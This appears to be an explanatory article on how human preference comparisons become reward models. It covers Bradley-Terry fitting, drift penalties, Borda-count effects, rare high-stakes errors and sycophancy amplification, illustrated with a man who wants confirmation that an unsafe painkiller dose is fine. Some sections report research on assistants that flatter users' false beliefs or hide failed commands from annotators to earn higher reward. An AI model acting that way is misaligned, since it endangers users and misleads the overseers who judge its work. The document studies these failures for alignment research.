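# Reward model errors in ambiguous, high-stakes and socially pressured conversations

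## How human comparisons become a reward model and an assistant

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers train the model on human comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. They then train an AI assistant to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is attractive because it lets developers train for qualities that nobody knows how to program, such as tact or clarity.

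The assistant learns from the reward model's scores, not directly from the annotators (the people who make the comparisons). If annotators chose badly, or the reward model learned the wrong pattern from their choices, the assistant learns the mistake too. These mistakes may be concentrated in conversations where the request is ambiguous, a bad answer does serious harm, or the user presses for agreement. Testing this takes care because an error can enter at several points between the annotator and the finished assistant.

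### From two answers to a score

In an invented example, a man has a box of painkillers whose leaflet sets a maximum of eight tablets a day. He tells an assistant that twelve a day is fine for an adult and that he has always taken twelve, and he asks it to confirm this. The policy, the language model that writes the answers, produces two replies. One agrees that twelve is fine for a healthy adult. The other gives the leaflet's limit of eight, warns that a higher dose can do damage before he notices anything, and suggests that he ring a pharmacist.

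Suppose an annotator reads both replies and picks the correction. The developer stores the prompt, the two replies and a mark for the preferred one. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this format, with the mark as a 0 or a 1, for tasks that have no ground truth to check a reply against. The record doesn't include why the annotator chose that reply, how sure she was, or whether she looked up the dose.

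The developer collects many such records on prompts of all kinds and fits the network with the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the margin, which is the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 4 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

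To fit the network, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In practice this means minimising the log-likelihood loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the answer the annotator preferred, $y_i^{-}$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the formula above.

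| Margin in favour of the correction | Probability that people prefer the correction | Loss if the annotator picked the correction |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss is much higher when the network scores the rejected response two points above the chosen one than when it scores them equally. Training pushes the scores apart until doing so no longer lowers the loss. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 73 chose the correction, the loss would be lowest at a margin of about 1. In principle, then, the margin reflects how divided people are.

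In practice the developer rarely has 100 judgements of one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public arena where users vote between chatbots. That arena ranked 130 language models on more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The network instead predicts the score from features of the text, which it has learned from other prompts. The score of a reply about painkillers therefore depends partly on what annotators liked in conversations about cover letters and recipes.

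Sun and colleagues also work out what a developer assumes about annotators by using the formula. The developer assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds her own bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. The developer also assumes that the difference between her two biases is a random draw from the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers.

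That last assumption is strong because it implies that annotators' opinions vary as much about a joke as about an overdose, and that their individual biases average out to zero. If most annotators instead lean slightly toward whichever reply agrees with the user, their biases do not cancel, and the fitted score includes that lean as if it were quality. This error is systematic. It has the same direction in similar cases, so more comparisons of the same kind will not average it out.

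### From the score to the assistant

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy writes the correction in one reply out of ten and otherwise agrees with the man, and the reward model ranks every correction above every agreeing reply. The developer then gets the correction 10% of the time with one draw, 34% with four, and 81% with sixteen. A larger N puts more optimisation pressure on the score, whether or not the score is right.

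Developers more often change the policy itself. They run reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes answers, receives scores and shifts toward whatever scored well, and they charge a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the state of the model before this training. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

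Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the base policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty exists because annotators compared answers similar to those the base policy writes, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like them.

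In the exact solution to this problem, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two answers, this multiplies the base policy's odds by $e^{\text{margin}/\beta}$. Suppose again that the base policy corrects the man one time in ten, and that the two replies are the only ones possible. If the reward model favours the correction by 2 points, the trained policy corrects him 23% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 45% with $\beta = 1$ and 86% with $\beta = 0.5$. If the reward model favours the agreeing reply instead, each cut in $\beta$ makes that reply more common.

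Under a drift penalty, a reward model can rank answers correctly and still push the policy further than the annotators' choices warrant, because doubling the margin between answers has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly, since any rescaling that keeps the order picks out the same best answer. This is true for best-of-N, but not under a drift penalty, where the size of the margin also matters.

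Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probabilities relative to the base policy, scaled by $\beta$. This method also passes any bias in the comparisons on to the assistant.

### Ambiguous, high-stakes and pressured cases

An ambiguous case is a prompt that has several reasonable readings, or one on which informed people disagree about the best answer. "How many of these can I take?" has several readings because the user has not named the medicine, said whether the patient is a child, or specified whether he means at once or in a day. A clarifying question can settle what he meant. "Should I take painkillers for my back or try to manage without?" is clear, but sensible people may answer it differently, even after the user gives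 more detail. Both kinds of prompt can produce contested comparisons, where annotators hold opposite preferences about the same pair of answers.

In a high-stakes case, a bad answer can cause serious harm. Examples include the man with the twelve tablets and a user who talks about suicide. A high-stakes case can still be easy to answer correctly. In the tablet case, the limit of eight is printed on the leaflet.

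Social pressure is any signal from the user that they want a particular answer. It ranges from a stated belief ("twelve is fine") to a third message insisting that the assistant is wrong. An assistant is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false or unsound view.

Logical robustness means keeping to a conclusion that follows from the facts when only the wording or the pressure changes. "Twelve tablets a day" and "three tablets, four times a day" describe the same dose, so an assistant that warns against one and approves the other is not logically robust. Neither is one that warns the man at first but gives way at his third objection. If he adds that his tablets are half the usual strength, the facts have changed and the assistant should reconsider. "My brother is a nurse and he says it's fine" is pressure but also weak evidence, so a test that counts every change of answer as a failure will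 penalise some reasonable changes.

The categories overlap. The man's request is high-stakes and pressured from the start, and it becomes ambiguous too if he leaves out which tablets he has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the finished assistant on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can be highly ambiguous. Typically no single message reveals the intent, so the assistant has to infer it from the whole conversation. If an assistant or a reward model does badly on conversations like these, a researcher cannot tell from the result alone whether the danger or the ambiguity caused the errors. To find out, the researcher has to run an experiment that varies one feature and holds the other constant.

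### What counts as an error

A reward model can score a factually wrong answer above a correct one, such as "twelve is fine" above the reply that gives the leaflet's limit. This is the easiest kind of error to study because researchers can check the answers against a key and easily run thousands of such pairs through a reward model.

A reward model can also score one reply well above another when people are divided between them. For example, two replies might both give the correct limit, but one bluntly tells the man to stop while the other first asks about his pain. If 100 annotators split evenly between the two, a margin of 2 would be too large, because it would imply that 88 of them prefer the same reply. The error is in the size of the margin, since neither ranking of this pair is wrong in itself. To detect it, a researcher needs many judgements of the same pair, which training data with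 one comparison per pair do not supply.

Finally, a reward model can give a high score to a reply that the user would reject on reflection. For example, a reply might state the limit correctly but reassure the man so much about the doses he has already taken that he never rings the pharmacist. He might rate it highly at first but resent it a month later. Researchers can ask people to judge replies again once they know more, or ask experts instead, but they must then argue that these later judgments are more trustworthy than the original ones.

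The distinctions matter most when the annotators are wrong. If most annotators really prefer the reply that approves twelve tablets, a reward model that predicts their choice has done what it was trained to do. It will look accurate on any new set of comparisons from the same people. The mistake shows up only when someone checks the reply against an outside source, in this case the leaflet.

*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a preliminary survey, instead groups errors by cause: model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralisation. These causes do not match the types of error one to one. Poor generalisation could produce a wrong dose in one conversation and an unearned margin in another, so knowing an error's type is not enough to identify its cause.

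### How much of training still rests on comparisons

Human comparisons are not the only training signal. Developers also write rules for how an assistant should behave. They use AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing or grading. They also train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Documents from 2025 and 2026 show that several large developers use human preferences alongside all of these, but the documents don't indicate the proportions.

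Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the plainest statement, listing "human-preference data" in the post-training dataset alongside instruction data and reinforcement learning data that include theorem proving. The card also lists reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" as a safety measure. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", which could mean comparisons, ratings or something else.

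Anthropic's documents give slightly more detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the company engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models by "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes the goal of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in a written constitution, so Anthropic evidently uses both comparisons and written rules. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" without specifying whether people or AI systems supplied the preferences. It adds that chats on which users leave feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, may be used in training. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but it is especially relevant here because the user is the judge, which in the painkiller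 case would be the man who wants to hear that twelve is fine.

OpenAI's recent documents don't mention human comparisons. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason and to follow the company's policies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data created by vendors and experienced professionals, user interactions, and synthetic data from the company's own models. OpenAI may still use comparisons, since the summary follows a form about where content came from, and comparisons could easily be counted as vendor-made data.

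Companies generally disclose little about how they train their assistants. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives xAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data. The wording of that item uses RLHF with human annotators as its example of what a developer should report. Nobody outside the companies knows whether comparisons account for half of an assistant's conversational training or a twentieth.

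Some of the newer signals still depend on comparisons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, one model writes a list of criteria for a prompt, such as factual correctness or tone, and a second model uses the list to judge two answers. Training rewards both models when the judgement matches the preference recorded in the dataset. A written rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect, but if the recorded preferences favour answers that agree with the user, training rewards rubrics and judges that favour them too.

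Human comparisons may matter more in these conversations than in training as a whole. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about its written rules for model behaviour, OpenAI separates domains with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, from questions with no agreed morally correct answer, and notes that different behaviours often need different training techniques. A program can check whether a reply contains the number eight, but a person, or a model trained on people's judgements, still has to judge whether the reply gets through to a man who has already made up his mind.

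## What theory predicts for divided opinion and rare cases

Annotators often disagree about whether a reply would get someone to listen, and a reward model has to reduce their judgments to one score per reply. Several researchers have derived what that score will be under specified assumptions about the annotators, data and training. Their theorems predict problems when annotators hold opposite views and when errors are concentrated in a small share of prompts. How often these problems occur in practice has to be measured.

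### The same margin for wavering and for division

Someone with a bad back asks whether to take painkillers or manage without. One reply recommends a short course of painkillers and the other recommends exercises. Suppose 60% of the recorded choices favour the painkillers. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest at a margin of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

Two very different populations of annotators could produce these records. In one, every annotator finds the replies about equally good and picks the painkiller reply 60% of the time, almost arbitrarily. In the other, 60% of annotators firmly prefer the painkiller reply and 40% firmly object to it. If the developer draws a new annotator for each record, both populations produce a 60/40 split and a margin of 0.41.

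Sun and colleagues show why the formula can't distinguish these populations. They derive it by assuming that annotators differ in their biases, but note that it also follows if the randomness is in each comparison instead. A good fit to the data is therefore not evidence for either assumption.

A larger network would not help, because the records don't show whether an annotator has a firm view or chooses at random. To find out, the developer would have to ask the same annotator about the same pair twice. An annotator with a firm view repeats her choice, while one who chooses at random, picking the painkillers 60% of the time, matches her earlier choice only 52% of the time.

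If people are nearly indifferent between the two replies, the assistant can give either one. But if they are firmly divided, either reply will displease many users, and the assistant would do better to ask what the user cares about or to set out both options. The developer can't tell which situation applies from a score for each reply.

Optimisation pressure then widens the gap. If the base policy writes each reply half the time, a drift penalty of $\beta = 1$ leads the trained policy to recommend painkillers 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.5$ raises this to 69%, and $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 98%, even though the reward model's margin is exactly right in all three cases.

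A developer might try to clean up the data by asking five annotators about each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of favouring the painkillers, the chance that at least three of five do so is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.68$$

Training on these majority labels raises the margin to 0.77, although the annotators' opinions are the same as before. With panels of fifteen, the majority favours the painkillers 79% of the time and the margin rises to 1.31. Majority voting is useful when annotators sometimes miss a right answer, but when they disagree about what is best, it mostly removes the minority view from the data. Real networks may not reach these ideal margins, so researchers have to measure how they score contested comparisons.

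### Reward learning as a Borda count

With three or more possible answers, divided opinion can change their ranking as well as the margins between them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions she was following, facts that only she could see, and random lapses of judgement.

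A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to another candidate, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any score to any answer.

Suppose the assistant can give three replies about the bad back. Reply A recommends painkillers, B sets out both options, and C recommends exercises. Sixty percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike painkillers and rank them B, C, A.

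| Reply | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 ahead of A, which predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% of annotators do. The fit is poor because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages. B's unanimous wins over C raise its score, and a higher score for B also raises the predicted share of people who prefer it to A.

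The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer compares. In this example, A gets the highest score when more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. Two developers with the same annotators could end up with different assistants if one samples many poor replies like C and the other samples few.

Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because it beats every other option head to head. B isn't obviously the wrong choice here, though, since nobody ranks it last. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the Borda result to argue that training on comparisons always involves some rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. The survey also reports that Dai and Fleisig object to the comparison with elections, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous range of answers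 and changes as the developer collects data.

Borda voting also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

#### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The students who depend on the grant lose far more than the others gain.

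Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points per user on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it. If the 20% gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right, but the comparisons would be identical. This is the idea behind another of their theorems, that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average value, however much data it has.

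They also prove that reward learning does rank answers by average value if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer. This condition is plausible for two versions of a cover letter, but much less so when one answer is a minor nuisance to most people and vital to a few.

A Borda count averages each answer's percentile across the annotators' rankings. It therefore ignores how much worse one answer is than another, which matters in high-stakes cases. If an annotator ranks a hundred replies to a question about dosage, the worst reply sits one place below the second worst, even if the worst could kill someone and the second worst is merely rude. The researchers point out that counting extreme preferences at full strength is also dangerous, because the assistant would then cater to whoever felt most strongly.

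They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs of replies by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model isn't given the standard used for each pair, so the standard is hidden context. They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful reply 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

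The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can then choose answers by the low end of their range, which penalises those that some annotators would have rejected. This cut how often the model preferred harmful replies to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The remedy depends on disagreement in the data. If nearly all annotators lean the same way, for instance toward replies that agree with the user, the range stays narrow and gives no warning.

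### How average accuracy hides rare errors

Suppose a reward model picks the answer that people prefer on 80% of comparisons for ordinary prompts, which make up 98% of the test set. On the remaining 2%, which are high-stakes, it does no better than a coin flip. Its average accuracy is

$$0.98 \times 80\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 79.4\%$$

A reward model that was equally accurate in all cases would score 80%. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.9 points, so nobody would notice the 0.6-point gap. Even a reward model that chose the worse answer in every high-stakes case would score 78.4%.

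The training loss also doesn't account for how much harm each error causes, because it weights all comparisons equally. If a wrong choice causes 1 unit of harm on an ordinary prompt and 100 on a high-stakes one, the 2% of prompts that are high-stakes account for 84% of the expected harm. Raising accuracy on those prompts from 50% to 80% would remove 0.6 units of harm per prompt overall and add 0.6 points to average accuracy. Raising accuracy on ordinary prompts from 80% to 81% would remove only 0.01 units but add almost a full point. A developer who compares models by average accuracy would choose the second improvement.

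A developer can fix this by weighting the important comparisons more heavily or by reporting accuracy on them separately. Both require someone to decide in advance which prompts are high-stakes. The arithmetic also doesn't show that reward models are worse on such prompts, and they could be better when the right answer is already published, for example in a leaflet.

### From a small error to a bad policy

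A reward model's average error on a single prompt can also be low even when it misjudges the answers that matter most, because the base policy may rarely write those answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They define the reward model's error $\varepsilon^2$ as the average squared difference between its scores and the true values, over answers drawn from the base policy. They measure the damage as regret, which is how far the true value of the chosen answers falls below that of a better policy's answers.

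The link between error and regret is coverage, which they write as $C$. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, $C$ is 1 divided by the probability that the base policy gives it. For any way of choosing answers, and any $C$ of at least 16 that some policy can reach, they prove that there is a case in which

$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For example, suppose the base policy corrects the man with the twelve tablets only once in a hundred replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correction is worth 1 and every agreeing reply is worth 0.2. The reward model scores the agreeing replies perfectly but gives the correction 0. It is wrong about only one reply in a hundred, so its average squared error is 0.01. But $C$ is 100, so the bound permits a regret of at least 0.25. In this example, a policy that follows the scores never corrects the man, so its regret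 is 0.8.

The more replies best-of-N samples, the more likely it is to return a rare one with an inflated score. Suppose one reply in a thousand assures the man, warmly and at length, that his body has adapted to twelve tablets, and the reward model scores it above all others. Best-of-100 returns this reply about 10% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it about 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, and they observed this in an experiment with school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers stayed high.

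Sriraman and Block (2026) later qualified part of that paper, which Block co-wrote. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they argue that squared error is the wrong measure for a reward model trained on comparisons. They instead count how often the model ranks a pair of answers wrongly, and they judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons its answers win against the base policy's. On these measures, best-of-N is optimal if the developer chooses N well, but too large an N still selects bad answers with high scores.

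This defence of best-of-N doesn't hold when some errors matter far more than others. Sriraman and Block themselves show that ranking nearly all pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a small loss in true value. Suppose the base policy writes an excellent reply 1% of the time, a decent one 1% of the time, and something worse otherwise. A reward model that ranks the decent reply above the excellent one misranks only 2 pairs in 10,000. Choosing the reply it scores highest lowers the win rate from 99.5% to 98.5%. If the excellent reply would have prevented an overdose and the decent one wouldn't, almost all the value is lost even though the win rate falls by only one point.

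The disagreement is partly philosophical. Sriraman and Block doubt that a true numerical reward exists when people only supply comparisons. Their doubt is reasonable for poems, but a medical case involves measurable harm that exists regardless of anyone's comparisons, and a win rate leaves it out.

### Biased feedback on a small share of prompts

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) examines how much data a developer would need to discover that feedback is biased on a small set of prompts. The paper compares two hypothetical worlds that are identical on ordinary prompts but differ in how good the answers are on a "hard" set, which makes up a share $\alpha$ of all prompts. A developer who can't tell which world she is in can't know which policy to choose.

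On ordinary prompts the labels are coin flips in both worlds. On hard prompts they lean away from 50/50 by an amount $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions in the two worlds. Only labels on hard prompts can therefore distinguish the worlds, and after $n$ prompts the developer has seen about $\alpha n$ of those. Let $\gamma$ be the average value lost by using the policy meant for the other world. Gaikwad derives that, in the worse of the two worlds, any learning method loses at least

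$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

where $\kappa$ measures how much one label on a hard prompt reveals. If 2% of prompts are hard and their labels split 60/40, $\kappa$ is 0.081. The developer needs at least 990 prompts before the bound allows her expected loss to fall to 5% of $\gamma$. Halving the share of hard prompts doubles that number.

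Now suppose the developer has a flag that correctly marks every hard prompt. She can draw prompts until the flag has marked enough of them, collect one label on each, and follow the majority. The number of prompts she has to draw to bring her loss down to $\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

With the same numbers, she draws about 7,500 prompts and asks for labels on 150 of them. The flag saves annotators' time, because nobody has to judge the other 7,350. This doesn't prove that the flag reduces the number of prompts needed, since the bound without it was "at least 990". Gaikwad describes the two bounds as matching in their dependence on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, up to constants.

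The construction also has a flaw. As Gaikwad writes the rule, labels favour the better answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and that agreeing with the user is better in the first world while correcting the user is better in the second. In the first world, 60% of labels favour agreement. In the second, 40% favour the correction, so 60% again favour agreement. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the developer can't tell which world they are in, however many labels they collect. The bounds hold only if the probability that labels favour a given answer differs between the worlds.

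The flawed version may be closer to the real problem. If annotators favour agreement whether or not the user is right, the error can only be found by checking an outside source such as the leaflet.

Gaikwad presents the preprint as a working paper open to revision and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. The preprint describes experiments but reports no results from them. Its bounds are best read as a sketch of how rarity makes learning harder.

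#### Could anyone build the flag?

Gaikwad suggests several ways to approximate the flag. Developers could look for prompts where a reward model predicts held-out labels badly, or where two reward models trained on different data disagree. They could also commission extra labels to test whether the feedback on suspicious prompts is skewed.

The first two methods would probably find contested comparisons more easily than systematic errors. If annotators consistently prefer replies that agree with the user, a reward model will predict their labels well and two models trained on their choices will agree, so neither method would flag the prompt. Both methods would do better if experts supplied the held-out labels.

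A flag for subject matter is more realistic. A classifier can look for prompts that mention medication or suicide, or for users who state a belief and ask the assistant to confirm it. Such a flag only marks where an error might be, so the developer still needs trustworthy judgements of the flagged cases. It will also miss some hard prompts, and Gaikwad calculates that a flag catching half of them doubles the number of prompts the developer has to draw.

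Another approach uses no flag and assumes that any comparison might be somewhat wrong. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) assume that, for every pair of answers, the recorded probability of preferring one is within a fixed distance of the ideal probability. They show that training for the worst case within that distance is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. The penalty grows as the policy favours one answer over another more strongly than the base policy did.

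This makes sense for small errors spread over all prompts, but it works poorly for large errors on a few. Suppose 70% of annotators approve the twelve tablets and an ideal judge would approve them 10% of the time. Covering that error requires a distance of 0.6, but the method's assumptions cap the distance below 0.3 if any comparison splits 70/30. Even a distance within that cap would penalise confident answers to every ordinary prompt.

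### Annotators who see only part of the situation

Annotators can also choose wrongly because they lack information, even if they reason perfectly about what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an annotator who sees only part of what the assistant did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. The reward model then learns how good the behaviour looks to the annotator.

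Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the annotator reads only the log. The assistant can run a command in a way that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. When the annotator sees no message, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try. She therefore values the empty log at −0.5 and prefers it to the visible error. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 80%.

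In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the policy leads the annotator to overestimate it more than she would overestimate the best policy, and so it earns a higher reward. The assistant need not intend to deceive anyone. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when the annotator is too sceptical. The assistant then fills the log with details that show it did the work, although she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues prove that if none of the policies that look best to the annotator is truly optimal, each of them must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

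A conversation can have the same structure. If an assistant tells the man that it has checked the manufacturer's website and found that twelve tablets are fine, an annotator who sees only the reply can't tell whether it checked. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without seeing the web pages the model has read. Their theorem covers errors caused by missing observations, not those of an annotator who has the leaflet and misreads it.

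Modeling what the annotator believes and correcting for it can remedy this in some cases, but not all. Suppose two outcomes produce the same log and the annotator considers them equally likely. If she values that log at 5, the outcomes might be worth 5 each, or 9 and 1. Her choices would be the same either way, so even unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of her beliefs would not reveal which values are correct.

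Lang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) ran four small simulations in which ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons hadn't determined which policy was best. They also prove that when the comparisons do determine this, small mistakes about the annotator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In real training, nobody records those beliefs, and they probably differ between annotators.

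### Where real training departs from the theory

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally common. A real dataset usually has one comparison per pair, and the policy determines which answers appear. Limited data are a particular problem for near-unanimous judgements. If one person in a thousand prefers the dangerous reply, the correct margin is 6.9, but a developer would need about a thousand judgements of that pair to expect one dissent. With fewer, she can't distinguish a margin of 5 from one of 7, and that difference changes the policy under a drift penalty.

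The theorem also assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently, whereas a neural network applies what it has learned from one prompt to another. This could help in rare cases. Thousands of comparisons in which annotators reward factual corrections might teach the network to score a correction about medication highly, even if it has seen few medical prompts. It could also hurt if the network has learned from cover letters that people like encouragement and applies that to medical prompts. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be stronger.

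Huang and colleagues prove that a bad case exists for a given level of error, but they don't show that a typical reward model resembles it. They acknowledge that their measure of error may make the bounds too pessimistic. Their setting also fixes the reward model in advance, whereas a developer who notices the policy drifting toward strange answers can stop training or collect new comparisons on those answers.

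Gaikwad assumes that hard prompts keep the same share and bias throughout. Questions about overdoses may be more common among real users than in the training prompts. Users also respond to what the assistant writes, so a user who meets resistance may press harder and turn an ordinary conversation into a hard one.

Each theorem deals with one difficulty, but the question from the man with the tablets can involve several at once. It is rare in the training data, annotators may disagree about how bluntly to answer it, and they may not have the leaflet. None of the theorems describes how these difficulties interact in a single reward model.

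## How a preference for agreement passes into the reward: a theory and its test

The man with the tablets has also told the assistant what he wants to hear. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how such a signal affects training. They trace how a preference for agreement in annotators' choices passes into the reward model's scores and then into the policy, and they test part of this chain on public reward models.

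The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. An answer has $A = 1$ if it endorses the belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects it. A policy's sycophancy is the probability that it endorses the belief, averaged over these prompts.

### When training makes agreement more common

Suppose the reward model is already fixed. As before, the best policy under a drift penalty weights each of the base policy's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. Shapira and colleagues derive from this exactly how much agreement changes on a given prompt:

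$$P_{\pi}(A=1) - P_{\pi_0}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

(They use $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity, so their version looks slightly different.) The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether training makes agreement more or less common. The covariance is positive, and agreement becomes more common, when the base policy's agreeing answers have a higher average weight than its correcting ones. The proof isn't specific to agreement, so the same formula holds if $A$ measures length or hedging.

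The formula becomes simpler when answers fall into two groups. Let $p$ be the probability that the base policy agrees, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. The change is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, every correcting answer scores 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $m_1$ is 2.72 and $m_0$ is 1. If the base policy agrees with the man 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees with him

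$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7 \times 1} = 54\%$$

of the time. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, the trained policy does so 2.7% of the time.

| Base policy agrees | Trained policy agrees, $\beta = 1$ | Trained policy agrees, $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |

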